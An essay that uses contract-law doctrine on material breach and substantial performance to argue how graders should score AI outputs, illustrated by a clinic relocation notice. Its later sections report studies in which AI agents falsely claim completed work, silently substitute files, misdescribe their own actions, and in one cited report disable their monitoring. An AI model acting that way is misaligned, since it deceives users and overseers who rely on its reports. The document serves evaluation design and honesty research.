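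The share of the work completed can be a poor guide to the benefit lost. In one of the *Restatement*'s illustrations, a seller agrees to ship 300 crates of onions in March, but government requisitions leave room for only 240 on the one available ship. The buyer refuses to take any. The failure is material and the buyer owes nothing, although the seller could have delivered 80 per cent of the onions. This is partly because the seller still has the onions. By contrast, WeaveBench, the computer-use benchmark, gives an agent that satisfies four clauses out of five a score of at least 0.60, whichever clause it missed.

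In two more illustrations, the shortfall is the same but the parts depend on each other differently. A company agrees to put up ten signs advertising a motel for $1,600 a year, but puts up only eight. If the missing signs don't appreciably weaken the others, the company can recover $1,100 a year, the contract price of those eight. If the signs form a series beginning "10 more miles to B's place", the gaps spoil the effect and the company recovers nothing under the contract. These illustrations concern contracts whose price divides among separate parts, but the reasoning also fits a list of instructions. A list of ten restaurants is still useful with two missing, but a recipe missing two of its ten steps probably isn't.

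England's Court of Appeal reached opposite results in two cases about work on people's homes. In *Hoenig v Isaacs* (1952), Hoenig agreed to decorate and furnish a flat for £750. A bookcase and a wardrobe had faults that would cost £55 to fix, and Isaacs refused to pay the outstanding £350. The court held that Hoenig had substantially performed, so Isaacs owed the balance less the cost of repairs. Lord Justice Somervell thought the case was close to the borderline, even though the repairs would cost only about 7 per cent of the price.

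In *Bolton v Mahadeva* (1972), Bolton installed central heating for £560. The system gave off fumes and left the house too cold. Repairs would have cost £174, or 31 per cent of the price, and Bolton refused to make them. The trial judge awarded him the price less a deduction, but the Court of Appeal awarded him nothing. According to isurv's *Bolton v Mahadeva*, the court considered both the nature of the defects and the repair cost as a proportion of the price. Lord Justice Sachs gave less weight to the amount of shoddy work than to the system's general ineffectiveness "for its primary purpose".

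The *Restatement*'s comments reject any simple rule based on the ratio of the loss to the price, which rules out a fixed cut-off somewhere between 7 and 31 per cent. They accept that the ratio may be significant, but they require a court to consider all the relevant circumstances. Replacing Kent's pipe, for example, would have meant tearing out parts of a finished house, yet the breach was trivial. The invoice record with a missing bracket is easy to repair, but the business can't use it until someone does. If Bolton's £174 of defects had been scratched radiators in a warm house, the ratio would have been the same, but he would probably have received most of his money.

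A percentage of failed terms is an even weaker guide than a percentage of the price, because a figure like one out of eight reflects only how the rubric's writer divided up the request. The £174 at least measures what somebody would have to spend.

### Whether the user can notice and repair the defect

Courts are less inclined to call a breach material when money will cover the loss, because a buyer with a good claim for damages has less need to walk away from the contract. According to the comments, compensation is less adequate if the injured party would struggle to prove the amount of the loss. In *L.L. Lewis Construction v. Adrian*, a 2004 Missouri case described in the treatise chapter on Faegre Drinker's website, a contractor's addition damaged the home that a couple had hoped to live in for the rest of their lives. Money could pay for the cosmetic problems, but the wooden floors had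 bent, and nobody could repair them adequately without tearing them out and starting again. The court counted this in favour of finding a material breach.

A model doesn't pay damages, so unless somebody corrects the output first, the loss falls on the user or whoever relies on what the user sends out. The nearest equivalent to compensation is the user's ability to fix the defect. A grader should ask whether the user would notice the defect before relying on the output, and how much work it would take to fix.

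The effort needed to fix a defect is a misleading test of materiality by itself. Output B is easier to fix than Output A, because the manager only has to change an 8 to a 1 rather than find eight words to cut. But if she overlooks both defects, the extra words in A do no harm, while the wrong date in B keeps patients away from the new clinic for its first week.

The expected loss from a defect is roughly *qr* + (1 − *q*)*h*, where *q* is the chance that the user notices the defect in time, *r* is the effort of repairing it and *h* is the harm if nobody notices. Suppose the manager would catch the wrong date nine times in ten, and 40 patients would each waste an hour going to the old building if she missed it. The expected loss is four hours of patients' time, plus a few seconds for the correction. If the clinic's software sends the notice without anyone reading it first, *q* is zero and the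 loss is 40 hours. No grader will know these numbers exactly, but even with guesses, a grader can see that the expected loss depends much more on *q* and *h* than on *r*.

Users are more likely to notice an error in something they already know, so errors in information they gave the model are usually easier to catch than errors in information they asked it for. The manager supplied the opening date, so she can check it at a glance. If she had asked the model to find out which buses stop near Mill Road, she would have little chance of spotting a wrong bus number.

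A grader should treat hidden defects more severely than a court would. Kent lived in his house for about nine months before he learned about the pipe, and he kept his claim despite the delay. Damages can make up for a hidden defect after it is discovered, but they don't help a patient who has already gone to the wrong building.

The user's skills and materials matter too. The *Restatement* gives the example of a buyer who receives a machine without a necessary attachment. The buyer can't make full use of the machine, but a court must consider whether the attachment is easily available elsewhere. Similarly, if a notice lacks the clinic's phone number, the manager can easily add it because he or she knows the number. A paragraph left in English is a more serious problem if nobody at the clinic writes Spanish well.

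### Forfeiture by the party at fault

Forfeiture is the factor that applies least well to AI outputs. A court is less likely to call a failure material if it comes late, after the party at fault has put a lot into the contract, and more likely to if that party can recover some of what it put in. A builder who has finished a house on someone else's land can salvage nothing. According to the comments, progress payments reduce the hardship, and in the Missouri case the court treated the payments the contractor had already received as a factor against him. A seller can also suffer forfeiture after making goods specially for one buyer or spending heavily on shipping them.

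A model has no payment to lose, which removes the main objection to the result in *Bolton*. Mahadeva could have spent £174 on repairs and had a working £560 heating system without paying the installer anything. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, criticised that result in 1983 because it thought people should pay for a benefit they have received unless the contract says otherwise. If the clinic's manager rejects Output B, then corrects the date and sends it, she too gets a good notice from a failed performance, but without leaving anyone unpaid.

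The forfeiture factor carries little weight even when a long agent run, such as the six-hour reorganisation of a company's files, uses up paid computing time and leaves work in place. The factor protects the party at fault, and here most of the loss falls on the customer. The money spent on the first run is gone whether or not the customer accepts the result, so it is no reason to accept.

The customer should compare the costs that still lie ahead. Suppose the run cost $60, a technician could repair the result for $10, and starting again would cost another $60 plus $20 to undo the agent's changes. The customer should pay for the repair, and should do the same if the first run had been free. Work left in place should therefore be considered as part of the cost of repair. It is a reason to keep the result and fix it, but the agent may still deserve a poor grade.

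A company can suffer forfeiture if it sells an agent's work at a price per finished task. If a customer rejects six hours of work, the company may be left with computing costs it cannot recover, and a court could weigh that loss as it would in other contract cases. But the loss is a reason for leniency about the company's bill, and an evaluator reporting how well the agent performed should ignore it.

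Courts treat an early failure as more serious because the party at fault has less at stake by then. An agent's early mistake is also often more serious, but because all its later work builds on that mistake. If the agent misunderstands at the start which folder it should reorganise, six hours of careful work will be wrong.

### Text that costs little to replace

The comments also explain perfect tender partly by forfeiture, since a seller who can resell rejected goods loses little. Nobody else will want a rejected notice about a clinic's move, but writing a replacement takes almost no effort. By the same reasoning, perhaps graders should reject a short text for any defect.

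This is mostly right as advice to users. The manager can get another draft in seconds, so she need not accept a fault she dislikes, even if others find it trivial. Cardozo would have had no reason to make Kent accept the pipe in his house if Kent could have replaced it in seconds.

But somebody has to check each new draft, and it may have a fault that the old one didn't. Suppose a model meets each term nine times in ten and failures on different terms are independent. The chance that a draft meets all eight of the clinic's terms is 0.9^8, or 43 per cent, so the manager will read an average of 2.3 drafts to find a perfect one. With twenty terms, the chance falls to 12 per cent and the average rises to more than eight drafts. She would do better to edit a nearly correct draft long before reading that many.

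The ease of replacing an output is also a weak argument for strict evaluation. It matters when the manager decides whether to settle for this draft, but it doesn't make 208 words any less useful to her. If an evaluator failed both Output A and Output B because either could easily be replaced, the grades would not show which model writes usable first drafts.

Sales law is less strict once the buyer has accepted the goods, because the buyer can then revoke acceptance only if a defect "substantially impairs" their value. A two-stage rule would suit text as well. Before anyone has used a draft, any defect justifies asking for another. After the clinic has sent the notice to its patients, only a serious error justifies a correction, because a second notice costs money and may confuse people.

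### The likelihood of cure

An injured party withholds its own performance to secure the rest of the exchange. It has less need to do this if the party at fault will probably cure the failure anyway, and a court is then less likely to find the failure material. Reasonable assurances from the party at fault count against materiality, while its defaults on other contracts count in favour. In one illustration, the seller of a $25,000 piece of land must prepare documents showing good title before the buyer's first instalment falls due. The seller fails to do so and gives no explanation. The failure is material, and the buyer can withhold the instalment.

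The grader asks whether the model will correct the failure before anyone relies on the output, which depends heavily on the setting. In a conversation, the manager can point out that the notice is too long and get a shorter one. If software sends each notice as soon as the model has written it, nobody will ask for a correction, so the factor always counts in favour of materiality.

A model's assurances deserve less weight than a builder's, because a model that promises to keep future notices under 200 words may have no record of the promise in its next conversation. Its past performance is better evidence. If it has exceeded the limit in most of its earlier notices, even after reminders, another reminder is unlikely to help.

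Courts have to estimate the chance of cure because they are reviewing a decision that the injured party made before knowing whether the other party would fix the failure. An evaluator can often ask for a correction and see whether the model makes one. If the evaluation doesn't allow a second attempt, the evaluator should leave out the chance of cure, so that the model doesn't get credit for a correction it never made.

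### The clinic's four notices

Suppose the manager will read the draft before it goes out and has time to ask for another. The model forfeits nothing if she rejects any of the notices, and it could probably correct all of them on request. The table leaves out these two factors because they don't distinguish one notice from another.

| Output | Benefit lost if the manager sends it unchanged | Noticing and repairing the defect | Conclusion |
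|---|---|---|---|
| A: 208 words | Almost none, because patients get all the information | A word count reveals it, and she can cut eight words or leave them in | Immaterial |
| B: opening date a week late | Patients stay away for the first week or go to the old building | She can change one character, but patients can't detect the error if she misses it | Material |
| C: names a patient | Almost none for the manager, because the harm falls on the patient | She can delete the name before sending, but can't take it back afterwards | Rejected under the condition, without weighing |
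| D: no slogan, unfriendly tone, plain headings | Patients learn where and when to go, though the tone may put some of them off | The slogan and headings take seconds, but a new tone means rewriting the Spanish | Probably immaterial |

Output C would have passed if the grader had treated the rule about patients' names as an ordinary term, because the manager gets nearly everything she wanted and the repair is easy. The materiality factors, like the rule on excusing conditions, give little or no weight to the patient's loss. That is the best reason for making the rule about names a condition before weighing the factors.

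Output B fails even though the manager would probably catch the error. That makes serious harm less likely, but the notice as delivered has the wrong date and so doesn't serve its purpose. She should correct the date before sending it.

Output D is the hardest to judge because it combines several small faults. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Walker & Co. v. Harrison* (1957) involved a similar set of complaints. A dry-cleaning business rented a neon sign for 36 months at $148.50 a month, with cleaning included. Soon after the sign went up, somebody hit it with a tomato. Herbert Harrison, one of the defendants, also complained of rust and cobwebs. He telephoned repeatedly, and in October he sent a telegram cancelling the contract. About a week later, the sign company sent a crew to deal with the problems. It then sued for the remaining $5,197.50.

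The trial judge said Harrison could easily have reached the cobwebs himself, and couldn't believe that there was much rust a week after installation. The remaining complaint, the tomato stain, was not enough to justify ending the contract. The Supreme Court agreed that the delay was irritating but immaterial, and held that Harrison had committed a material breach himself by refusing to pay.

Harrison treated his annoyance as if it were a lost benefit, and a grader of Output D could easily do the same, because the notice's stern, official tone is unpleasant to read. But the Michigan judge's method works less well when faults combine. Each defect in Bolton's heating system might have seemed tolerable on its own, but together they left the house cold and full of fumes. A grader should therefore assess each fault separately, and then assess what the output still provides despite all of them.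 Output D still tells patients in Spanish where and when the clinic is moving. If the manager had wanted an invitation to a party at the new building, the same three faults could well have been material, because a friendly tone would have been most of its purpose.

### The objection that materiality is a gut judgment

This weighing may only disguise a gut reaction. In *A New Look at Material Breach in the Law of Contracts*, Andersen (1988) argued that a judge can apply a test based on the "essence" of a contract only through "a gut-level judgment", and he called the *Restatement*'s factors incoherent. The treatise on Faegre Drinker's website quotes his objection at length. An experienced judge might manage without a theory. But the people who most need to know what a material breach is are those deciding whether to cancel a deal that has gone wrong, and most of them don't have that experience.

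The treatise adds that trial courts usually only mention the factors and pass the question to the jury with little analysis. In a 2004 Texas pipeline case, the jury had to decide whether the subcontractor had failed to comply with the contract, which establishes whether there was a breach but not whether it was material. *Dissecting Contract Breach Terminology Warranties and Remedies Part One* (2023), an article for construction lawyers, finds the decisions on material breach full of inconsistencies and objects to treating breach as a choice between two categories.

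The critics are right that the factors do not produce an answer by themselves. The *Restatement*'s own comments call the standard "necessarily imprecise and flexible". But a list of factors can make judges give reasons that other people can dispute. In the Missouri case, the court wrote down a finding on every factor, including the many messages the owners had left asking the contractor to come back. A sceptic may suspect that the judges made up their minds first, since all five factors favoured the owners, but can still check whether a repair would really have meant tearing out the floors.

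A grader can get the same advantage by writing a sentence on each relevant factor before giving a verdict. The manager can confirm or reject a claim such as "Patients would miss the first week and could not tell that the date was wrong," but the word "material" alone beside Output B gives no reasons to check. The satisfaction rate also depends on judgment, because somebody had to decide how to divide up the terms, but the percentage doesn't show those decisions.

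Andersen proposed a narrower test. A breach should count as material only if cancelling the contract would protect what the victim still stands to gain from later performance, without needlessly harming the party at fault. Damages can deal with what has already gone wrong. His test is clearer than the list of factors, but it can't help grade the clinic's notice, because once the notice is finished there is no future performance to protect.

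It does fit the decision about whether to let an agent keep working. Suppose an agent is renaming 5,000 files and overwrites one of the first ten because two files had the same name. The damage so far is small, but the customer has good reason to stop the agent, since the same mistake could destroy many more files. If the agent had instead overwritten a much more valuable file at the end, the loss would be greater, but there would be no files left to protect by stopping it.

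## Deliberate departures and honest disclosure

The last factor in section 241 is good faith. Two models might each send the clinic's manager Output A, the 208-word notice, one because it miscounted the words and the other despite counting correctly. The manager gets the same notice from both, so a grader needs a reason to score the deliberate departure lower. The case for a lower score seems stronger if a model also tells her that the notice has 198 words.

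### The wilful builder

Cardozo offered no leniency to a builder who swapped the pipe on purpose. "The willful transgressor must accept the penalty of his transgression," he wrote in the opinion, which Open Casebook's *Breach and Damages* reprints. McLaughlin, in dissent, agreed that the rule depended heavily on the contractor's good faith.

Some courts applied the exclusion strictly. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania (1941) held that even a finding of substantial performance could not help a plaintiff whose failure the jury had found wilful. The court also quoted the contracts scholar Samuel Williston, who called it "pretty severe doctrine" to let any conscious deviation, however slight, defeat the whole claim.

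The *Restatement* is less strict. Good faith, under section 241(e), is only one of five factors, so even bad faith doesn't necessarily make a failure material. The official comment, which Open Casebook prints, describes "wilful" as a less precise term that courts have often used when weighing good faith.

In one illustration, a builder agrees to build a supermarket for $250,000. He finishes everything except a compressor cover, which he refuses to build because he is angry about an unrelated deal. Another builder would make the cover for $300. The owner refuses to pay the remaining $40,000. The builder's spite counts against him, but the owner has lost very little, and money can easily make up for it, while the builder would forfeit a great deal without the payment. The breach is therefore not material, and the builder can claim the $40,000, less damages for the missing cover, whereas under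 Cardozo's rule he would apparently have lost all of it.

In *Vincenzi v. Cerro* (1982), the Supreme Court of Connecticut softened its position on deliberate departures from a contract. The owners of a new $91,000 house in Bridgeport argued that their builders could not rely on substantial performance because they had wilfully left work undone. Several of the court's earlier decisions supported the owners, but the court treated a conscious departure as one factor among several. The defective and incomplete items came to about $2,060, and only a front-step railing and two electric plates were outstanding when the city certified the house for occupation. The court upheld the builders' right to the balance, less deductions.

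The older view survives in California, where jurors must decide whether the party claiming payment made a good faith effort to comply (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. 312. Substantial Performance*, 2025). Several decisions cited under that instruction allow no wilful departure at all.

A grader should follow the *Restatement* here. If a model leaves the headings plain after deciding that bold type looks ugly, the manager can still fix them in seconds, and rejecting the notice would be far worse for her than the plain headings.

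### Why a deliberate breach might deserve more

Some economists and judges would give no weight to whether a breach was deliberate. Suppose a caterer has agreed to provide a firm's lunch for $5,000, and another customer offers $9,000 for the same day. The firm can hire a replacement for $6,000. If the caterer takes the better offer and pays the firm $1,000, the firm still gets lunch at the price it agreed, and the caterer ends up with $8,000 instead of $5,000. The theory of *efficient breach* treats damages as a price, so a party who pays them has done nothing wrong. Klass (2014), in *Efficient Breach*, calls the theory the most widely known economic claim about contract law, and a widely criticised one.

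The *Restatement* partly supports this view. *An Information Theory of Willful Breach* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2009) quotes the *Restatement*'s position that the law of remedies has generally not distinguished wilful breaches from others. So bad faith can help decide whether a customer may reject the work, but it doesn't usually increase the deduction.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar defend higher damages for wilful breach. They reject as circular the traditional explanation that a deliberate breach offends against the sanctity of contract. They argue instead that a deliberate breach is evidence of other misconduct. Someone who breaks a promise deliberately is more likely than average to cut corners whenever he can get away with it, and the extra damages punish him for the other things he has probably done that nobody caught.

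That inference can be strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one contractor in ten is a habitual cheat, that cheats deliberately swap materials in half their jobs, and that other contractors do so in one job in fifty. Discovering a deliberate swap then raises the chance that the contractor is a cheat from 10 per cent to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.018), or about 74 per cent. If cheats and other contractors make accidental swaps equally often, discovering an accidental swap leaves the chance at 10 per cent.

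The same reasoning applies to a model, since the model that wrote one notice will write thousands of others. But this is a reason to investigate the model, not to mark down the notice. Unlike a court, which can't inspect every other house a contractor has built, an evaluator can run the model on another thousand notices and count the unexplained departures. That is fairer and more accurate than punishing one output for what it might imply about the rest.

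The economic defence of breach is weaker for AI outputs than for caterers because it depends on compensation. Shavell argues that breach is not immoral if the party at fault must pay for the whole loss, but that it might be if damages fall short, as they probably do. When a grader takes five points off a model's notice, the manager receives no compensation, so the deduction can't excuse the model's departure from an instruction in the way the caterer's payment excused the breach.

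### When a model treats a penalty as a price

Language models disagree about efficient breach. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) collected 158,388 decisions from five leading models. They asked each model whether a party should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side.

In a summary for Vanderbilt's law school, Rizner reports that, with no instruction to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent. All five models did the arithmetic correctly, finding that breach became profitable at about $2,001. Telling a model to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0.

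Rizner and Krzus also tested contracts with a *liquidated damages* clause, which fixes in advance what a party must pay for not performing. The clause raised the rate of recommending breach by 8.9 points on average, by 18.1 for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 19.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's rate was already at the maximum. Earlier experiments by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan found the same tendency in people, who were more willing to break a contract for profit if it included such a clause.

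The models in this study were advising a client, not deciding whether to obey their own instructions, and newer models have since replaced them. The study is still a reason to be careful about showing a model its penalties. If the clinic's standing instructions read "naming a patient loses 50 points", a model might treat naming a patient as an option if it accepts the penalty, whereas "Never name a patient" rules that option out. Stating the penalty does less harm for ordinary terms, where the manager might well accept eight extra words for a clearer explanation of the bus routes.

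Hiding the penalties doesn't solve the problem in training, because reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring outputs more likely whether or not the model sees the rubric. If a false claim of completion gains 20 points and loses 5 in penalties, training will favour it.

### What a grader can observe

Even with people, it is hard to say whether a breach was "wilful". *When Is a Willful Breach Willful?* points out that most breaches result from a sequence of events, in which one can almost always find both deliberate and accidental ones. With Kent's house, for example, the plumbing foreman chose to order pipe without naming a maker, but nobody seems to have chosen Cohoes pipe. Cardozo emphasised the inattention, while McLaughlin emphasised the ordering.

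A model's intent is even harder to establish, but a grader can check what the model did and what it told the user. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) define an *overclaim* as a final response that asserts work or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. An agent that says it read a file it never opened has overclaimed, regardless of its motive or the quality of its work.

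An unflagged substitution is another observable sign, and the closest to Kent's pipe. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models on 200 tasks with something broken or missing. In one kind of task, the agent could not open the file it had to use, but the same folder held a readable file with a similar name. GLM-4.5 answered from the wrong file without reporting the problem in 90 per cent of cases. In another kind, the file-reading tool was broken. Kimi-k2 answered without reporting the failure in 97.5 per cent of cases, and even the best model, GPT-4.1, did so in 27.5 per cent. They counted an agent as honest if it disclosed what it had done, even if it had made up the contents of a file. That is a sensible test of honesty, but made-up contents are useless to someone who needed the real file, even when the agent discloses them.

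Newer models have the same problem on tasks they could have finished. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files, with 20 runs of each task, and checked which files each agent had opened. The test was lenient, as a whole file counted if the agent had read one distinctive line. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs. In those incomplete runs, 52.8 per cent of the final responses claimed a complete review, 27.5 per cent did not mention the gap and 19.6 per cent admitted it. Claude Opus 5 misled users least often, in 59.0 per cent of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6-luna most often, in 96.2 per cent. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones had not reliably produced the behaviour, so the rates for everyday work may be lower.

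The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8 per cent. An evaluator would have ranked these agents last if scoring only the defects found, but among the best if scoring only honesty.

Evidence from ordinary use supports this. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that coding agents had given to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 per cent. In a separate set of 339 claims from cases where the agent backed down after a user objected, 69.3 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported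 "Done", but had sent it to the wrong repository. The agent traced its mistake only after the developer noticed that the original request still showed conflicts. Users needed a median of three further messages to deal with a challenged report, and some cases took far more.

Users also complain of *execution misrepresentation*, in which an agent gives a false account of its own actions. It appears in 679 (10.3 per cent) of the user reports of agent failures collected for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), though this figure does not measure how often it occurs across all tasks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied what it had done.

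Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, all nine reports that the evidence did not support had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. The sample is small, but a grader with limited time should probably check claims of success first. Admissions could become less reliable if developers began to reward them for their own sake.

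These signs don't prove bad intent. One report in the study by Yang and colleagues gave the number of pending tasks as 14 when it was 10, which looks like an arithmetic error. The broader the definition of "wilful", the milder the penalty should therefore be. The *Michigan Law Review* version of *When Is a Willful Breach “Willful”?* argues that if the term covers only people who behaved inefficiently, the law can in theory punish them with any severity. A broader definition also catches people whose breach was reasonable. Graders can harshly penalise a model for claiming it ran a test when the record shows that no test ran. They should be much milder in enforcing any rule against "deliberate departures", because it would also catch a model that openly exceeded a word limit to keep the clinic's phone number.

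### Scoring the work and the report separately

Yang and colleagues conclude that success at a task and faithful reporting are distinct properties, and that evidence of one can't vouch for the other. A grader can keep them apart as follows:

1. Grade the output against the specification before reading what the model said about it.
2. List the checkable claims in the model's report, including any general claim that the work is complete.
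3. Compare each claim with the record, such as the files the agent opened and the results of its tests.
4. For each shortfall in the work, mark the report as disclosed, silent or misreported. Set aside any claim that the record can't settle.
5. Publish the two results side by side, without letting a good report raise the task score or good work excuse a false report.

A disclosure counts only if it is specific. If the AI writes "The notice has 208 words because I kept the directions," the manager learns which term failed and by how much. A line like "Some requirements may not be fully met" could go at the bottom of every output, and she would soon stop reading it.

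Output B, which gives the opening date as 8 March instead of 1 March, shows why the report matters. As before, suppose that the manager would normally catch the error nine times in ten and that missing it would waste 40 hours of patients' time. What the model tells her could change her chance of catching it a great deal, as in these illustrative figures:

| What the model tells her | Chance she catches the error | Expected loss to patients | Task result | Report result |
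|---|---|---|---|---|
| It used 8 March because an email from the builder gives that date, and she should check | 99% | 0.4 hours | Material failure | Disclosed |
| Nothing about the date | 90% | 4 hours | Material failure | Silent |
| It checked the date against her message | 50% | 20 hours | Material failure | Misreported |

The task result is the same in all three cases because the notice is identical. To avoid counting disclosure twice, the grader should score the task as if the model had said nothing and use the difference in expected loss to guide the report score. If software sends the notice without anyone reading the message, disclosure doesn't save anyone an hour, so the model should have asked about the conflicting dates before finishing.

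Graders need to judge silence more carefully than a false statement. If the model noticed that the two dates conflicted and said nothing, the grader should treat that as concealment. If nothing in the record suggests that it noticed, the silence is just part of the original mistake. Smyth and colleagues had a clearer case because their prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

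Disclosure lets the user accept a departure or have it corrected, but it doesn't cure the breach. With an ordinary term, she may decide that she prefers the result. She has no such choice with Output C. A model that names a patient and discloses this deserves full marks for the disclosure, but the notice it wrote still fails.

### The risk of punishing disclosure

Separate scores don't remove every incentive to conceal. If the grader can find a shortfall without help, admitting it doesn't lower the model's task score. But if the grader would otherwise have missed it, the model gets a higher task score by reporting falsely than by reporting honestly. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may already create this incentive, because a grader may rate a report that discloses partial coverage below one that claims to be complete. They did not test that explanation, but they note that OpenAI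 blamed earlier false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

The penalty needed to deter false reports depends on how often the grader catches them. If admitting a shortfall loses *a* points and the grader catches a false claim with probability *d*, the false claim scores better on average unless the total loss when caught is more than *a*/*d*. Yang and colleagues measured two detectors that could supply a value for *d*. GPT-6 Astra, asked only to find unfaithful claims, caught 59.71 per cent of them. FaithDetector, which uses the same model with guidance based on their catalogue of common misreports, caught 86.98 per cent. If admitting a shortfall loses 20 points, the loss for a false claim would have to exceed 33.5 points with the first detector and 23 with the second. Both figures would rise if models learned to write false reports that the detectors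 missed.

A heavier penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. About 9 per cent of FaithDetector's alarms were wrong by the researchers' labels. In one case, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked that the file was there. The researchers had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

The alternative is to reduce *a*. In training, a developer can ignore a model's admissions when calculating the task reward, so that admitting a shortfall never lowers that reward. Some unfinished work will then earn credit, but it would have earned the same credit if the model had not disclosed the shortfall. An evaluator reporting how well a model works should instead use every admission, because readers need an accurate task score.

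A model that accurately reports doing half the task should get the same report reward as one that accurately reports doing all of it. If admissions earned a bonus, a model could gain reward by failing and admitting it. A false admission should lose marks like any other false claim.

OpenAI has tried something close to this. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), it trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer and rewarded honesty separately from task performance. The confessions seldom missed misbehaviour. *Split Personality Training* objects that this training changes the same parameters the model uses for its normal work, so it could in theory make that work worse. The paper's own method puts honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the model does the task.

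In separate work on o3, OpenAI reported reducing false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding an honest admission of failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that work. When these models left a review incomplete, they still claimed complete coverage 48.4 per cent of the time and misled the user in some way 93.6 per cent of the time. We can't tell from these figures how much the training helped, because there was no version without it for comparison. Part of the explanation may be that impossible tasks give a model practice in admitting what it couldn't do, while the agents reviewing files had to admit skipping work they could have done. Developers could try adding long, tedious but feasible tasks to the training, and then check the reports against the files that the agents opened.

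## Deductions, corrections and partial acceptance

Outputs A and D probably pass, since their failures are immaterial, but neither deserves full marks. Under contract law, their author would receive the price less a deduction for the defects, so the grader must decide how large the deduction should be. For a failed output, the grader must decide whether to give credit for a later correction and whether any part is worth keeping.

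### Cost of completion and difference in value

The usual measure of damages is the *cost of completion*, meaning the cost of finishing the job properly. The alternative is the *difference in value* between what the owner received and what the contract promised. Under Cardozo's rule, the owner receives the cost of completion unless it is "grossly and unfairly out of proportion to the good to be attained". The cost of replacing Kent's pipe was out of proportion in this way, so he could claim only the difference in value.

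The two measures can differ greatly. In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal & Mining Co* (Supreme Court of Oklahoma, 1962), Willie and Lucille Peevyhouse had leased their farm to a mining company for five years. The company promised to repair the land afterwards, partly by filling in pits along the property line so that fences could cross them. It mined the coal but never did the repairs, which would have cost about $29,000 and added only $300 to the farm's value. A jury awarded $5,000, which was more than the whole farm would have been worth after the repairs, and the court cut the award to $300.

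The majority held that the repairs were "merely incidental" to the lease's main purpose, which was to mine and sell coal at a profit. It also thought an ordinary owner would be most unlikely to pay $29,000 for a $300 improvement. Four justices dissented. Justice Irwin pointed out that the couple had refused to sign the lease without the repair clauses, and that the company could have estimated the cost before it signed. He preferred the approach of a Minnesota court, which had allowed an award of $60,000 in a similar case even though the finished land would have been worth only $12,160.

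The dissent has the better argument about what the couple wanted. The majority inferred the importance of the repairs from the general purpose of a coal lease and the price of land, although it had direct evidence from the negotiations. A grader can make the same mistake with the clinic's slogan by reasoning that a notice about a move works well without one. If the manager has already sent back two drafts because the slogan was missing, that is far better evidence of how much she cares about it.

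### A preference with no market price

The House of Lords' *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth* (1995) offers a compromise. Forsyth ordered a swimming pool with a maximum depth of 7 feet 6 inches. The builders made it 6 feet 9 inches at its deepest and only 6 feet where people would dive. The trial judge found that the pool was safe for diving and that the missing depth had not reduced its value. The only practical way to get the promised depth was to demolish the pool and build another, which would cost £21,560.

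The trial judge awarded Forsyth £2,500 for loss of amenity, meaning the enjoyment he had lost. The Court of Appeal instead gave him the full cost of a new pool. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, restored the £2,500.

Lord Jauncey used the example of a man who orders a house with one course of blue bricks and gets yellow ones. The house is sound, so his loss is the pleasure of seeing blue bricks rather than the price of rebuilding. Lord Mustill thought a loss like this should still earn some compensation, because people often hire builders to suit their own tastes, without thinking about resale price. If a builder could avoid paying by showing that the average buyer would be just as happy, part of his promise would be "illusory". Economists call the value a person places on something above its market price the *consumer surplus*, and Lord Mustill thought courts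 should compensate people for losing it even though nobody can measure it precisely.

This answers much of McLaughlin's complaint about Kent's pipe. Under American law, Kent's whim was worth nothing unless he had made it a condition. Lord Mustill's approach would award him a modest sum for it without letting him refuse to pay for the house. Graders should treat a request for British spelling the same way, and deduct a little credit for American spelling even if every reader understands the text equally well.

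The case is less useful as a guide to the size of the deduction, because nobody disputed the amount in the House of Lords, and Lord Jauncey declined to say whether the judge should have awarded it at all. The £2,500 was 3.6 per cent of the total price for the pool and its enclosure, and about 12 per cent of the cost of a new pool.

### A deduction for an unfriendly tone

Each of the three legal measures has a counterpart measured in time. The cost of completion becomes *r*, the minutes the user would need to repair the defect. The difference in value becomes *u*, the usefulness lost if she leaves it unrepaired. Loss of amenity becomes *t*, an allowance for her stated taste. For a defect she has noticed, the deduction is the smaller of *r* and *u* + *t*, because she can choose to repair it or leave it.

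Courts are more generous to owners than this. They award the cost of completion even when it somewhat exceeds the benefit, and switch to the difference in value only when the cost far exceeds the benefit. That margin partly protects owners who want the work for personal reasons that a market price doesn't reflect. A grader who has already included *t* needs this margin less.

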